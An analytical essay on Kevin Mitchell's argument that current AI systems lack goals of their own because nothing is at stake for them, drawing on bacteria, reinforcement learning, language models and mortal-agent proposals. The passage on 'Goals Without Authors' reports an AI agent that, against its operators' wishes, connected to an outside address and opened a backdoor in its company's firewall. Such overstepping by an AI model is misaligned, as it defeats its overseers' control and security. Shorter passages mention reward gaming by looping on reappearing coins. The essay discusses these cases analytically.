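# Kevin Mitchell's argument that AI systems lack goals because nothing is at stake for them

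## What Mitchell claims, and how staying alive gives an organism goals

A goal, in the everyday sense, is an outcome that something acts to bring about. Kevin Mitchell holds that goals first arose with living things, which must keep working to continue existing, and that today's AI systems have no goals of their own because their existence does not depend on anything they do. His view is primarily about biology, so most of the support for it concerns cells.

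Mitchell is an associate professor of genetics and neuroscience at Trinity College Dublin. According to The Transmitter's profile *Kevin Mitchell*, his research has moved from the genes that direct nervous system growth in flies and mice to the biology of agency, the capacity to act. In *Free Agents*, Mitchell (2023) argued that beings capable of choice evolved from lifeless matter, and that this capacity reaches its peak in human free will.

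Mitchell makes the claim about AI in scattered remarks. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text and then usually undergo further training to follow instructions. In *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, an interview with the AI researcher Robert Yang, Mitchell (2025) doubted that scaling them up would produce general intelligence, since they are neither alive nor anchored in the world: "They can't die. They don't have any goals." He had made a broader claim in a 2023 podcast interview, Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time*. He said that no artificial system yet counted as an agent, because none had the "precarious nature, where what it does determines whether it continues to exist". This includes systems built on reinforcement learning (RL), in which actions that earn more reward become more likely, although Mitchell did not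 single them out. "Nothing is at stake" is a summary of these remarks, not a quotation, and the remarks concern only present systems. On the separate question of consciousness, Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, likewise agreed that current AI lacks it but thought it a stretch to rule it out in principle.

Some terms that are not Mitchell's own help clarify what he is denying. A *stake* is what a system stands to lose, for itself, if its actions fail. An *intrinsic goal* arises from the system's own organisation and needs, whereas a *borrowed goal* is one that a system serves only because people built, trained or instructed it to. A *functional goal* is one that people attribute to a system because it explains the system's behaviour, wherever the goal came from, as when someone predicts a chess program's moves by supposing that it is trying to win. Mitchell's denial makes most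 sense as a denial of intrinsic goals, which is compatible with saying that the chess program is trying to win.

### The bacterium and the eight criteria

Mitchell starts from the simplest organisms that act. In *Origins of Purpose*, he told Challenger that nobody who wanted to understand aerodynamics would begin with the space shuttle. His usual example is a bacterium. Suppose one is swimming in water where sugar and a toxin seep from the same source. Moving towards the sugar brings it both food and harm. What the cell does will depend on more than the sugar, but the first question is why either chemical should count as good or bad for anything.

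The most exact version of the answer is a paper with Henry Potter, also of Trinity College. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, defend agent causation, which is causation by a whole agent and not merely by its parts or its surroundings. They propose eight criteria that a system should meet:

1. Thermodynamic autonomy: the system has a boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
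2. Persistence: it continues through time.
3. Endogenous activity: it starts some of its actions from within, without waiting for a stimulus.
4. Holistic integration: its parts depend on one another so heavily that no single part or pathway accounts for what the whole does.
5. Low-level indeterminacy: the physics of its smallest components leaves more than one future open.
6. Multiple realisability: its behaviour depends on patterns that many different microscopic arrangements can produce.
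7. Historicity: its past, and that of its ancestors, explains why it responds as it does.
8. Agent-level normativity: outcomes count as good or bad for the whole system.

Potter and Mitchell drew up the list to answer philosophers who think that an organism never really causes anything, because its environment, some mechanism inside it, or the physics of its particles already causes everything it does. Much of their answer relies on endogenous activity, holistic integration, low-level indeterminacy and multiple realisability. The account of goals depends mainly on thermodynamic autonomy, persistence, historicity and agent-level normativity, so a reader could accept it while doubting, for example, the treatment of quantum physics. Mitchell would object to separating the two arguments in this way. He told Mounk, in *Kevin Mitchell on Free Will*, that beings with real choices could never have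 emerged in a deterministic universe.

### A boundary, and the work of keeping it up

A bacterium's membrane separates its inside from its surroundings. Inside, chemical reactions feed one another in loops. In Mitchell's toy version, A makes B, B makes C, C makes D and D makes A. Creating and maintaining this order takes energy. The cell takes in fuel and uses it to do work, and so stays *far from equilibrium*, meaning that it remains different from its surroundings only while energy flows through it. Following the biochemist Nick Lane, Mitchell thinks this process began in porous rock at hydrothermal vents on the ocean floor, where a natural gradient of protons could have powered some early organic chemistry until a fatty bubble closed around it. He calls this story speculative, and his argument about goals depends little on it.

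The membrane also insulates the cell from many outside events. Some of the events that do affect the cell act through receptors, which are proteins that span the membrane. When a sugar molecule binds to the outer end of a receptor, the receptor changes shape and its inner end sets off a chain of reactions, although neither matter nor energy has crossed the membrane. Potter and Mitchell call this informational causation. The receptor passes on a signal about the surroundings, and the signal's effect depends on the condition of the cell. This is how the sugar can attract the bacterium and the toxin can repel it, whatever their physical properties.

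*Persistence* here means an organism's continued existence as an organised pattern, maintained by its own work. A rock lasts without doing anything because it is hard and chemically inert. A bacterium regularly replaces its atoms, and what survives is a pattern of processes, each of which keeps others within the limits the whole needs to continue. It must keep finding food to power these processes, and if it stops working, it soon stops being a bacterium. The bacterium therefore has something at stake, since fuel from the sugar and damage from the toxin both affect whether it continues to exist.

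A candle flame also needs fuel and keeps its form while its matter changes, so these features alone are not enough for goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) press this point in *A Matter of Time* against theories that identify agency with robust self-stabilisation. A flame, a hurricane and a thermostat all show stable or recurrent behaviour, and if an observer need only spot a preferred state, then "agency" no longer separates a system's own norms from norms that outsiders assign to it. The objection would succeed against a view that required only energy flow and persistence, but Mitchell's requires more. A flame has no ancestors whose success at burning shaped how it responds to fuel, and no part of it detects a draught and moves it to shelter.

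### How sugar comes to be good

In the version Mitchell gave to Challenger, natural selection is close to a mathematical truism: things that tend to persist will persist, and things that don't won't. He thinks it applied to bubbles of chemistry before there were any organisms. Once DNA could store the configuration of a cell, and cells could copy their DNA, selection could act on lineages. Cells whose responses kept them alive left descendants with the same responses.

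This is the basis of what Potter and Mitchell mean by historicity. A bacterium swims towards sugar using proteins that link the chemical to the movement, and it has those proteins because ancestors with the link outlasted rivals without it. Potter and Mitchell distinguish the triggering cause of a response (here, the sugar at the receptor) from its structuring causes, the long history that gave the sugar its effect. Sugar means something good to the bacterium because approaching it was adaptive in the past, and the toxin means something bad because retreating from it was. This value depends on the relation between the chemical, the response, and the history of survival behind the response, not on the chemical alone.

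Mitchell argues that staying alive gives an organism a purpose, and that purpose gives rise to value and meaning. He told Mounk that atoms and the sun have no purpose, but a bacterium's purpose is to survive and reproduce. Outcomes can be good or bad relative to a purpose, which philosophers call *normativity*. Signals about those outcomes can therefore matter to the organism. As Mitchell put it to Challenger, "Nothing matters to a rock but things matter to a bacterium." His working definition of meaning is information that has some value for an organism relative to its goals.

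Historicity also means that an organism can make mistakes. Potter and Mitchell say only that the meaning of a stimulus is "often" well aligned with its effect on survival, since the meaning reflects how the stimulus affected earlier generations. A bacterium might swim straight towards a new poison that resembles sugar. Unlike a rock that rolls into a river, the bacterium would be making a mistake by its own standard.

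The first step is the vulnerable one, because organisms that have survived by being good at persisting do not necessarily aim to persist. Challenger raises this doubt at the end of the interview, suggesting that animals may only appear to pursue goals, which evolution has placed there. Mitchell admits to anthropomorphising when he says that a bacterium swims because it "wants" to reach the food. He then compares natural selection to an engineer. If he had made a robot whose job was to persist, he says, it would have a purpose because he put it there, and selection gives the bacterium a purpose in the same way.

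That comparison implies that a purpose can come from outside and still belong to the bacterium. If so, an intrinsic goal can have an outside source. The bacterium's goal would have to be distinctive because the purpose is the bacterium's own continued existence, which the bacterium itself works to maintain. This is a reconstruction, but Mitchell seems to need something like it. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly contrast a hammer, whose function a user or designer assigns, with an organism, whose parts contribute to the organisation that keeps those same parts working.

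The argument also relies on only a modest kind of value. Sugar can be good *for* the bacterium even if the world is no better for having the bacterium in it. Some readers may want the word "goal" to mean something more, such as a goal one is aware of having. Mitchell agrees with them about the facts, since he told Mounk that a bacterium is not conscious of its goals and cannot think about them.

### The whole cell acts

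The signal from the receptors reaches the flagellum, a long rotating filament that propels the bacterium. The bacterium finds its direction by comparing the current sugar concentration with that of a moment ago, so even the simplest case of following a gradient requires some record of the recent past. (Mitchell told Challenger that the bacterium compares its front end with its back end, but he rejected that description in Big Biology, and his paper with Potter also describes a comparison over time.) Mitchell describes the movement as serving *homeostasis*, which means keeping internal conditions such as energy or temperature within the range needed for survival.

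Mitchell thinks all this looks like a reflex, with the parts seeming to push the bacterium around, because laboratory experiments vary one sugar and hold everything else constant. Outside the laboratory, the bacterium meets the sugar and the toxin together, in places that differ in temperature, acidity and crowding, and its response depends on the combination. Potter and Mitchell report that a cell's metabolic state constantly modulates the pathway behind chemotaxis, which is movement up or down a chemical gradient. Two bacteria with the same sugar at their receptors can therefore behave differently if only one is short of energy. Mitchell told Challenger that one such cell might also go towards the food while the other doesn't, because something that happened recently has left them in different states. No fixed amount of sugar makes up for a given amount of toxin, since the balance depends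 on what the particular cell needs and what it has recently been through.

Potter and Mitchell argue that the sugar is good for the whole cell, rather than for its metabolic enzymes or genes. Their reason is agent-level normativity. The whole cell survives or dies, so selection shapes its control systems around what is relevant to the whole. In an animal's body, most cells give up any chance of reproducing directly, and copies of their genes go on only through the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Their functions therefore come to serve the animal's survival and reproduction. On this view, the animal, rather than its individual neurons, feels rewards and punishments, and the rewards guide the animal.

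Potter and Mitchell use the same point against philosophers who hold that beliefs and desires cause actions and that the agent is merely where they occur. They reply that only an agent can have a belief or a desire, and that the operation of all these states together, with the history that gives them meaning, is the agent causing something. A critic could grant that every desire needs an owner and still insist that the desire does the causing. The argument about goals can leave that dispute open because it requires only an owner, one thing for which the sugar is good and the toxin bad. The cell whose survival is in question is the obvious candidate.

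Potter and Mitchell treat all eight criteria as dimensions along which systems vary by degree. They expect "agency profiles" to differ between systems, and possibly within one individual at different times of life. They conclude that organisms plausibly satisfy most or all of the criteria, and that other things might too. Mitchell also avoided drawing a sharp line when he spoke to Challenger. He said that a cell that adjusts its internal chemistry to a change in the food supply is acting "in a sense", and that one that swims to the food is doing more. His flat statement that LLMs have no goals is slightly at odds with this view. For it to be true, LLMs would have to score at or near zero on the dimensions that give rise to goals, not just lower than a bacterium.

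### Goals beyond survival

Bacteria inherit most of their policies for what to do. Animals with nervous systems can learn as individuals, and Mitchell told Mounk that in doing so they could "develop new goals". He attributes this partly to their bodies. A bacterium can move through the world, but an animal with limbs, tentacles or mouthparts can also manipulate what it finds, so it can soon encounter more situations than any set of inherited rules could cover. Evolution supplied some basic motivations and policies, and individuals build on them.

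Animals build on their inherited goals largely through reinforcement learning, in the biological sense that predates machine learning. When an animal tries one of several options and it turns out well, the animal becomes more likely to choose it again. If it turns out badly, the animal tries something else. What counts as turning out well depends at first on inherited standards, such as those that make food good and injury bad. Potter and Mitchell maintain that even learned value is relative to the whole organism. But learning lets animals value things their ancestors never met. For example, a dog that is always fed after a tin is opened will come running when it hears a tin.

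Animals with bigger brains can pursue longer-term goals. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about a thousand cells, some 300 of them neurons. It can't see or hear, so it knows only what it touches or smells, and it chooses among a handful of movements. Animals with many layers of neurons between sensing and moving can use the extra processing to model the world, plan, and pursue short-term goals as part of long-term ones. Mitchell gives the example of someone who decides to take a degree and must then keep that goal for four years while it shapes what they do each day.

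People can also think about their goals. In the conversation with Mounk, Mitchell imagines someone who wants to be more responsible about money and knows that friends will tempt them, so they put a hundred euros into a retirement account at the start of the month instead of the end. He told Challenger that people inspect their motives all the time, changing some and overriding others. By this stage, goals are only remotely connected with staying alive; for example, few students enrol in a degree to survive, though it may help them do so.

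This distance helps Mitchell answer an obvious objection to tying goals to survival. People fast in protest, sometimes to death, and others knowingly die for a country or a faith. If goals come from the need to persist, these people should be impossible, or at least malfunctioning, yet they often seem to be the most purposeful people.

Reproduction can explain some cases in which an organism acts against its own survival. Selection acts on lineages, and a parent that dies defending its young may leave more descendants than one that runs away. A hunger striker with no children is harder to explain this way.

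Mitchell's account of learned goals offers a better reply, though applying it to self-sacrifice is a reconstruction. The need to persist explains why there are creatures to whom anything matters, and it provides their first motives, but it does not dictate every goal they later form. The hunger striker's body keeps signalling that food is good, much as the bacterium's receptors do, and the striker weighs that signal against a commitment that grew out of years of experience and reflection. The bacterium beside the toxin was already weighing one consideration against another, but the striker can do so with considerations that were not inherited, and can ask whether they are worth dying for. The striker also has something at stake, since a hunger strike gets its force from the fact that the striker has a life to lose.

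If, as this reply allows, a person can have a goal that defeats their own persistence, then serving persistence is not what makes something a goal. Mitchell could fall back on the claim that only creatures shaped by the need to persist ever come to have goals, or that whoever has a goal must have something to lose, whatever the goal is. The hunger striker's case is consistent with both claims, but the bacterium example establishes neither. It shows at most that having something at stake is one way a system can come to have goals.

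## Why language models and reinforcement learners fail Mitchell's test

In February 2025, Mitchell told Robert Yang that LLMs can't die and have no goals, and complained that they were "not doing anything". He did not explain how these points are connected. Given his views on biology, the natural reading is that a system that can't die has nothing to protect and therefore nothing to aim at, but this is an inference.

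Mitchell was only denying that language models by themselves have goals. A moment later he told Yang, who puts them inside simulated characters with a control system, that this felt like building "artificial life forms or things that are agents". So a language model might be part of something that has goals.

Most of Mitchell's remarks from 2023 concern what an AI system would need. In *Free Agents*, he wrote that intelligent behaviour is good or bad only relative to an agent's goals, and that a system has to act on the world to learn what causes what, but he did not add that existing systems have no goals. That October, on Brain Inspired's *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell* (2023), he said that an artificial system that acts may need "some reason to act one way versus another". Organisms, he said, get theirs from a "master utility function", staying alive, to which all their other purposes trace back.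 When the host asked whether life was special in this respect, Mitchell said he had an intuition that it was but found it hard to articulate. He also allowed that some other master function might do the same job.

Mitchell told Big Biology that no artificial system yet has an existence that depends on what it does. This is his only remark broad enough to cover RL systems, so this report reconstructs the detailed verdicts below, on an LLM and a game-playing program, from his account of the bacterium. Each verdict depends on what keeps the system running, who set its standard of success, and what it loses when it fails.

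### A language model and the last train to Porto

To make an LLM, engineers first give a neural network a large body of text and have it assign a probability to every token (often a word or part of a word) that might come next. The network's error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce the average error. In a second round, before users prompt the model, people write good answers to requests or pick the better of two answers, and engineers adjust the weights to make such answers more likely.

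Suppose the user asks for the last train from Lisbon to Porto, and the model names one that doesn't exist. The answer fails the user, who wanted to get home, and the company, which wanted accurate answers. It may still be fairly good text prediction, since last trains often leave around the time it gave. People set all three standards. The wrong answer may leave the user stuck in Lisbon overnight, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

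Errors during training change a network's weights, but a network that predicts badly is no more likely to disintegrate than one that predicts well, and either can be stored on a disk for years. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) draws a similar contrast from the work of Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who traces thinking to how living bodies maintain themselves. If a chatbot had this self-maintaining autonomy, its output would help sustain the underlying model, and the wrong words would damage it.

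Companies do withdraw models that give bad answers, however, so a model's survival depends to some extent on what it does. This is a problem for the wording Mitchell used with Big Biology, because a model that will be withdrawn if it answers badly seems to meet it. He can't reply that the model depends on people, since a pet goldfish does too. But the goldfish's body must constantly turn food into its own tissue, and if it stops, its owner can't save it. The model does no such work to maintain its weights, so if the company deletes them, no effort by the model to keep itself going has failed. Mitchell's test works only if it requires persistence in the full sense, in which the system's own work keeps it in existence.

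A running computer raises another difficulty because it is also far from equilibrium. Ordinary memory chips lose their contents almost at once unless the machine keeps refreshing them, so the working copy of an LLM exists only while energy flows. As with the candle flame, this is not enough. Jaeger (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that organisms use the energy to build constraints, structures such as enzymes and membranes that channel the chemistry inside the cell. These constraints help build and maintain one another, which Jaeger calls organisational closure. A computer also has constraints, such as its circuits and power supply, but factories made them and computing cannot repair them.

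It is also unclear which part of a running computer would have the goals. The chip stays out of equilibrium, but any goals would presumably belong to the model, which engineers can copy to a different chip. Jaeger stresses that computer designers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, and that cells have no such division. For example, the same bacterium that seeks sugar falls apart when it runs out of energy.

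Mitchell's complaint that LLMs aren't doing anything has held up less well, because developers now connect them to tools and let them carry out long tasks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such agents as text predictors that developers later adapted for control, whereas brains are built to control behaviour and predict as a by-product. Despite this difference in origin, the agents do act. Boudry observes in *What Does AI Want?* that LLMs will sit impassively forever if nobody asks them anything. A developer could change this with a timer that sends a prompt every minute, but it would be odd if the timer gave the model goals. Passivity was probably never the important point, since an agent that spends all day damaging a company's database is active but still has nothing to lose.

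### A game player and its points

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Imagine a game in which a character collects coins and avoids ghosts. The designer awards 1 point for each coin and takes away 10 for touching a ghost. Training then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

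E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program runs as long as it has electricity and the designer chooses to keep it running. When the character dies, the program subtracts 10 and restarts the level.

Suppose the designer swaps the signs, so that ghosts earn points and coins lose them. The same training method will produce a player that hunts ghosts and avoids coins. Neither player is any better off than the other. A mutation can similarly rewire a bacterium to swim towards a toxin, but the toxin still kills it. The designer's edit changed what counts as success in the game, whereas the mutation changed only how the bacterium responds to the toxin, not what is good for it.

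Animals also learn by reinforcement, so Mitchell can't say that the game player lacks goals because of how it learns. The difference has to be that a designer chose the game player's reward, while the animal inherited its own.

An animal's inherited sense of reward can be wrong by another standard that also belongs to the animal, namely what its body needs. Saccharin tastes sweet to a rat but provides almost no energy, so a starving rat that filled up on it would be following its sense of reward and still making a mistake. For the game-playing program, the only other standard is what the designer had in mind. If the program finds a corner where coins keep reappearing and circles there for ever, that may not be what the designer wanted, but nothing has gone wrong for the program.

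### Did evolution lend the bacterium its goals?

The bacterium didn't choose its standard either. Natural selection shaped its responses over many generations, much as training shapes a model's over many adjustments, and both processes keep the responses that do well by some measure. If a model's goals are borrowed because training put them there, it is hard to see why the bacterium's aren't borrowed from evolution, especially since Mitchell himself compares selection to an engineer.

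Human intentions in a system's past don't make all its goals borrowed, so it isn't enough to answer that engineers have intentions and evolution has none. Brewers, for example, have bred yeast for centuries to suit their beer. The beer's flavour matters to the brewers and not to the yeast, but sugar is good for the yeast, and would be even if brewers had selected every one of its genes.

History can't separate a bacterium from an LLM either, although Potter and Mitchell give it a large role in explaining why sugar means something to a bacterium. An LLM's responses also have structuring causes in its history, a very long series of adjustments that each depended on how well earlier versions had done. And if meaning depends entirely on ancestry, sugar would mean nothing to a bacterium that chemists assembled from scratch, even if it were identical to a natural one, swam towards sugar and lived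 on it. Mitchell could accept that result, but he would then have trouble explaining why evolutionary history creates goals and training history doesn't.

Mitchell's argument is stronger if it relies on self-maintenance. Training needs a measure of success that someone has chosen, and almost any measure will do. Engineers could train the same network to predict text backwards, and the result would last just as long on the disk. Natural selection has no separate measure, because whatever tends to persist is what remains. The bacterium's standard is its own continuation, which applies at every moment, whether or not selection is still going on. The last bacterium on Earth, unable to divide, would still have reason to avoid the toxin, and so would the assembled bacterium. But once engineers have finished training an LLM, the training measure no longer applies unless someone decides to use it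 again.

This reply identifies a real asymmetry without appealing to anyone's intentions, but it has trouble with reproduction. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. If a goal is intrinsic only when it serves the system's own upkeep, the salmon's goal of spawning seems to derive from its lineage and not to be intrinsic to the salmon. The benefit to offspring explains why selection produced the behaviour, but that is the same kind of explanation as saying that training produced an LLM's behaviour. Mitchell would do better to fall back, as with the hunger striker, on the claim that whoever has a goal must have something to lose. An LLM would then lack goals of its own, whatever they were about, because there is no self-maintaining system for them to belong to.

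That version needs the extra premise that only a self-maintaining system can own a goal. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) come closest to arguing for it in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They start from the fact that any situation contains far more detail than a creature could consider. To pick out what is relevant, the creature must have goals that the details could help or hinder, and an organism's most basic goal is to stay alive. They conclude that true internal motivation can arise only from precariousness. In their view, algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance, because people have already defined the problems for them.

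LLM agents make this less convincing than it may have been in 2024. If someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, without saying where to look, the agent may well open the right files and ignore the rest. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that those files are relevant to the user's goal and not to the agent's. That is fair, but it means that a system can pick out what matters to a goal without owning the goal. Whether a system can find what is relevant is then no evidence of whether it owns the goal. The premise needs separate support, and Mitchell left it open when he told Brain Inspired that another master function might work. He has shown that LLMs lack the kind of goals that bacteria have, but not that they have no goals of their own.

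### Goals from outside

Jaeger is much less cautious. He grants that algorithms can have purposes and even some autonomy, such as the ability to choose among tasks without human intervention, but says their goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". In his view, a self-driving car acts on someone's behalf, as does every other program that appears to act. Machine learning only hides this, because engineers impose the task indirectly, through a huge dataset. On this view, even the cleverest LLM can't set its own goals and never will, since it is by definition a program for a specific task, however abstract.

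The appeal to definition is weak because how engineers define a network's task doesn't settle what the trained network ends up doing. Jaeger's point about self-manufacture is stronger, and he follows it further than Mitchell does. He accepts that software can imitate self-production, and that researchers have known this since early work on cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that update by fixed rules. But he thinks such a simulation is extremely unlikely to count as alive, partly because software is separate from hardware, which cuts the simulated organism off from the physics of the machine it runs on. Mitchell, however, wrote in *Free Agents* that artificial general intelligence would require systems that act, and he counted software entities in simulated environments as possible candidates.

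In a summary of a new paper, *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Shea (2026) says that organisms and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But AI agents currently act for purposes that others have imposed on them, while organisms have purposes of their own. This puts Mitchell's point better than "they don't have any goals", because it denies only that AI agents have intrinsic goals.

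Shea adds that the purposes of AI agents remain external even when they start to pursue goals that conflict with what people want. The AI safety organisation LawZero calls such behaviour "implicit agency", the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* opens with a case that researchers at Alibaba reported in December 2025. An alert led them to discover that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a backdoor in the company's own firewall. If the agent was pursuing a goal that nobody at Alibaba had, it isn't obvious whom it could have borrowed that goal from.

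If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, it will heat a room that is already too hot. Nobody wanted this, but few people would conclude that the thermostat had acquired a goal of its own. An AI agent is far more capable, and its behaviour may be worth describing in terms of goals where the thermostat's isn't, but it too can act against everyone's wishes without acting from needs of its own. A borrowed goal therefore needn't be one that anyone approves of, and an agent with nothing at stake can still do a great deal of damage.

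Shea and Jaeger disagree most sharply about the future. Jaeger says algorithms "are (and will always remain) tools for real agents". Shea denies that only biological organisms can have purposes of their own, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could already be starting to develop them. He thinks people can choose whether to let this continue, and could instead develop AI into increasingly powerful tools while keeping living things as the only source of purpose.

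## What would give a machine something at stake

Mitchell thinks an agent could be artificial. After describing on the Brain Inspired podcast how a living thing's parts keep one another organised, he added that "you could probably build an artificial system that has that kind of architecture". His claim that AI systems lack goals is therefore about how engineers build them now. He called it an open question whether an AI with that architecture would have to be a form of artificial life.

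In the same interview, he gave a rough list of what general intelligence may require. Besides a reason to act, the system needs a world to act in, which could be simulated. It also has to learn as an individual from what happens there and apply what it learns to unfamiliar situations.

The epilogue of *Free Agents* argues mainly for the need to act. In *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence* (2023), an excerpt from it, Mitchell points out that someone who only watches X precede Y can't tell whether X causes Y. They have to prevent X and see if Y still happens. He thinks either a robot or a software entity in a simulated world could run such tests. But a robot arm could push blocks off a table to learn which ones fall and have nothing to lose whatever the blocks did. The epilogue comes closer to the idea of a stake when Mitchell notes that animals have little energy, time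 or experience to spare, and suggests that this pressure may drive them to grasp general causes. That is still a claim about how animals became clever, and engineers could reproduce the pressure by rewarding a program for answering quickly and using few resources.

Mitchell ends the epilogue with the advice to "build something with the architecture of an entity and let the algorithms emerge" (quoted in Alfonseca, 2026, *Natural and artificial intelligence*). Developers of LLM agents have mostly started with the algorithm instead. Mitchell doesn't specify the architecture, but he responds to one candidate in his conversation with Yang.

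### Agents that get bored

Yang's company, Altera, puts simulated characters, sometimes a thousand in one world, into Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and trade. Each character consists of several modules. For example, one infers what other characters want, and another predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with the result. A filter passes only important information to a central controller, which makes the high-level decisions.

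Most of this runs on language models. Yang told Mitchell that developers can prompt copies of the same model to do different jobs, such as planning, talking and picking movements, and that the copies can send each other messages in ordinary language. A software library gives each character information, such as the fact that it is holding a pickaxe, by translating the game's internal code into English. Early characters would promise a player something and then not do it, because separate modules chose the words and the actions. Yang's team fixed this by having the character form an intention first and sending it to both modules.

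The characters also have a boredom level, a single number that rises with time and falls whenever something interesting happens, as judged by another language model. When the number crosses a threshold that the developers set, the central controller receives the message that it feels bored, and it can look for something else to do. Mitchell liked this because it let an agent use information about its own internal state to change its behaviour.

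Hunger works in a broadly similar way, but it tracks something the animal needs. If one of Yang's characters ignores its boredom, the number rises and nothing else about the character changes, whereas a bacterium that fails to respond to a shortage of fuel falls apart. So boredom gives the character a reason to act only in the sense that the developers programmed the number to affect its behaviour.

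Mitchell also asked whether the characters just carried out their prompts or had to work out for themselves how to follow them. One of Yang's stories suggests the latter. His team had told one character to run the town as mayor and another to spread a religion devoted to pasta. When some villagers went missing, the mayor called for a search party. His son, a recent convert, merged it with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the lost villagers home. Nobody had prompted the characters to plant torches. The torches show impressive planning, but they served goals that came from the prompts, so they are weak evidence that the characters had goals of their own.

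Mitchell called the characters "mortal in a sense", since they can die without virtual food. Yang replied that they don't fear death and that, unlike people, they can come back. He thought developers could give them every human quality except that fear. On Mitchell's account, the absence of fear wouldn't show much about whether the characters have something at stake, because a bacterium does and presumably fears nothing. Their ability to come back is a more serious problem for the idea that they have something at stake.

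### A robot that needs its battery

Homeostatic reinforcement learning ties reward to a need. The designer picks an internal quantity, such as battery charge, and a target for it, *h\**. If *h* is the current level, the gap between them is

D = |h* − h|

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it shrinks the gap:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a delivery robot's target is 80% charge, since engineers often avoid full charge because it wears out lithium batteries. At 50% the gap is 30. If the robot plugs itself in and reaches 70%, the gap falls to 10 and the reward is 20. If it starts at 80% and charges to 100%, the gap grows from 0 to 20, so the reward is −20. The same amount of electricity is good or bad depending on how charged the robot already is, much as sugar attracts a hungry bacterium more than a well-fed one.

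The formula also stops a robot from collecting points forever by repeatedly draining and refilling its battery, like the game player circling in its corner of reappearing coins. A robot could do this if it earned a point for every percentage point it charged. With homeostatic reward, draining the battery from 80% to 60% loses the robot 20 points and refilling it earns 20, so the robot gains nothing. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the refill comes one step later, the robot loses 2 points overall, because −20 + 0.9 × 20 = −2.

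A robot can have several needs at once. Suppose its battery is 30 percentage points below target and its motor is 40 degrees too hot, and the designer counts one degree as equal to one percentage point. If the two gaps are treated as the sides of a right-angled triangle, the robot's overall distance from its targets is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and its reward is the amount by which it reduces that distance. Charging fully would leave a distance of 40, for a reward of 10, while cooling down would leave 30, for a reward of 20, so the robot does better to rest first. If the motor were already cool, charging fully would earn a reward of 30. This is a fair imitation of an organism weighing one need against another, although the designer has chosen how much each need counts.

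The formula doesn't require the quantity to be something the robot needs. A designer could replace battery charge with the number of red objects in view, set a target of four, and train the robot in the same way. Battery charge is different because the robot stops working without it. If the designer set the target at 10% but the robot needed 15% to get back to its charger, it could follow its reward perfectly and strand itself. The coin-collecting program's only standards of success were its points and what its designer had in mind. The robot does seem to have a further standard, since its motors need a certain current whatever the target is.

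Even so, the stranded robot stays intact, and if someone plugs it in a month later, it will start working again. The robot needs its battery only to operate, whereas an organism also needs fuel to maintain its body.

### Agents that can die

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, propose making more of the agent depend on what it does. They start from two conditions. The agent must be part of the environment it acts in, so that events can alter its sensors, its motors and the policy it uses to choose actions. It must also be mortal, meaning it can enter states that it can't recover from and that no outside reset will undo. Most reinforcement learning programs don't meet the second condition, because the level starts again when the character dies.

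They suggest simulating this with an agent whose energy would leak away steadily and fall further with each action. As its energy fell, its vision could blur. Wear could weaken its motors or disable a joint, and damage could corrupt its memory or the network that selects its actions. Bad decisions would then leave the agent worse at making decisions. Of the designs discussed here, this one comes closest to meeting Mitchell's demand that what a system does should determine whether it continues to exist.

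The proposed drive is *empowerment*, roughly how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. If an agent can choose among four actions that reliably lead to four different rooms, its empowerment over that one step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If its battery is dead, all four actions lead to the same place, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period will therefore avoid dying, even if nobody has written a separate reward for survival.

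Christov-Moore and colleagues give an outline and report no experiments of their own. They rely on simulations by other researchers, including some in which agents were rewarded for keeping a wide variety of future paths open. Those agents went straight to food when their energy was low and explored more freely when it wasn't. This is good evidence that such an agent will behave as if survival mattered, which is enough for a functional goal. But we can't tell from it whether survival matters to the agent, because a program with nothing to lose could behave the same way.

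Christov-Moore and colleagues also say that vulnerability and mortality "necessitate" a drive to maintain oneself. This seems too strong. A mortal agent rewarded only for finding red objects might ignore its energy level and die. Natural selection removes organisms that behave like this, so the survivors have the drive. In a laboratory, researchers have to build the drive in, as the empowerment proposal does, or run many generations of agents and let those without it die out.

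### Whether a programmed need is a real stake

The objection that a designer chose the machine's need isn't decisive. Brewers have bred yeast, but sugar is still good for the yeast and not only for the brewers. Mitchell reasons similarly about free will. He told Mounk that people can be responsible for what they do without being the ultimate cause of their own characters, since being the ultimate cause would require having started the Big Bang. He hasn't applied this to machines, but by the same reasoning a robot's need could belong to the robot even though an engineer put it there.

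The objection that machines can be copied is harder to dismiss, because if persistence is the continuation of an organised pattern, a perfect backup preserves the pattern while the robot does nothing. But backups seem to make loss less likely without making it harmless. A microbiologist can keep near-identical bacteria in a freezer, and the one swimming towards the toxin still has something to lose. A backup from last night would also lack whatever the robot learned today. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an outsider might restore parts of a dead agent, but that death is still final from the agent's point of view if it can do nothing to bring about the rescue. Engineers could also build a machine that nobody could copy, by letting its skills depend on the quirks of one piece of analogue hardware.

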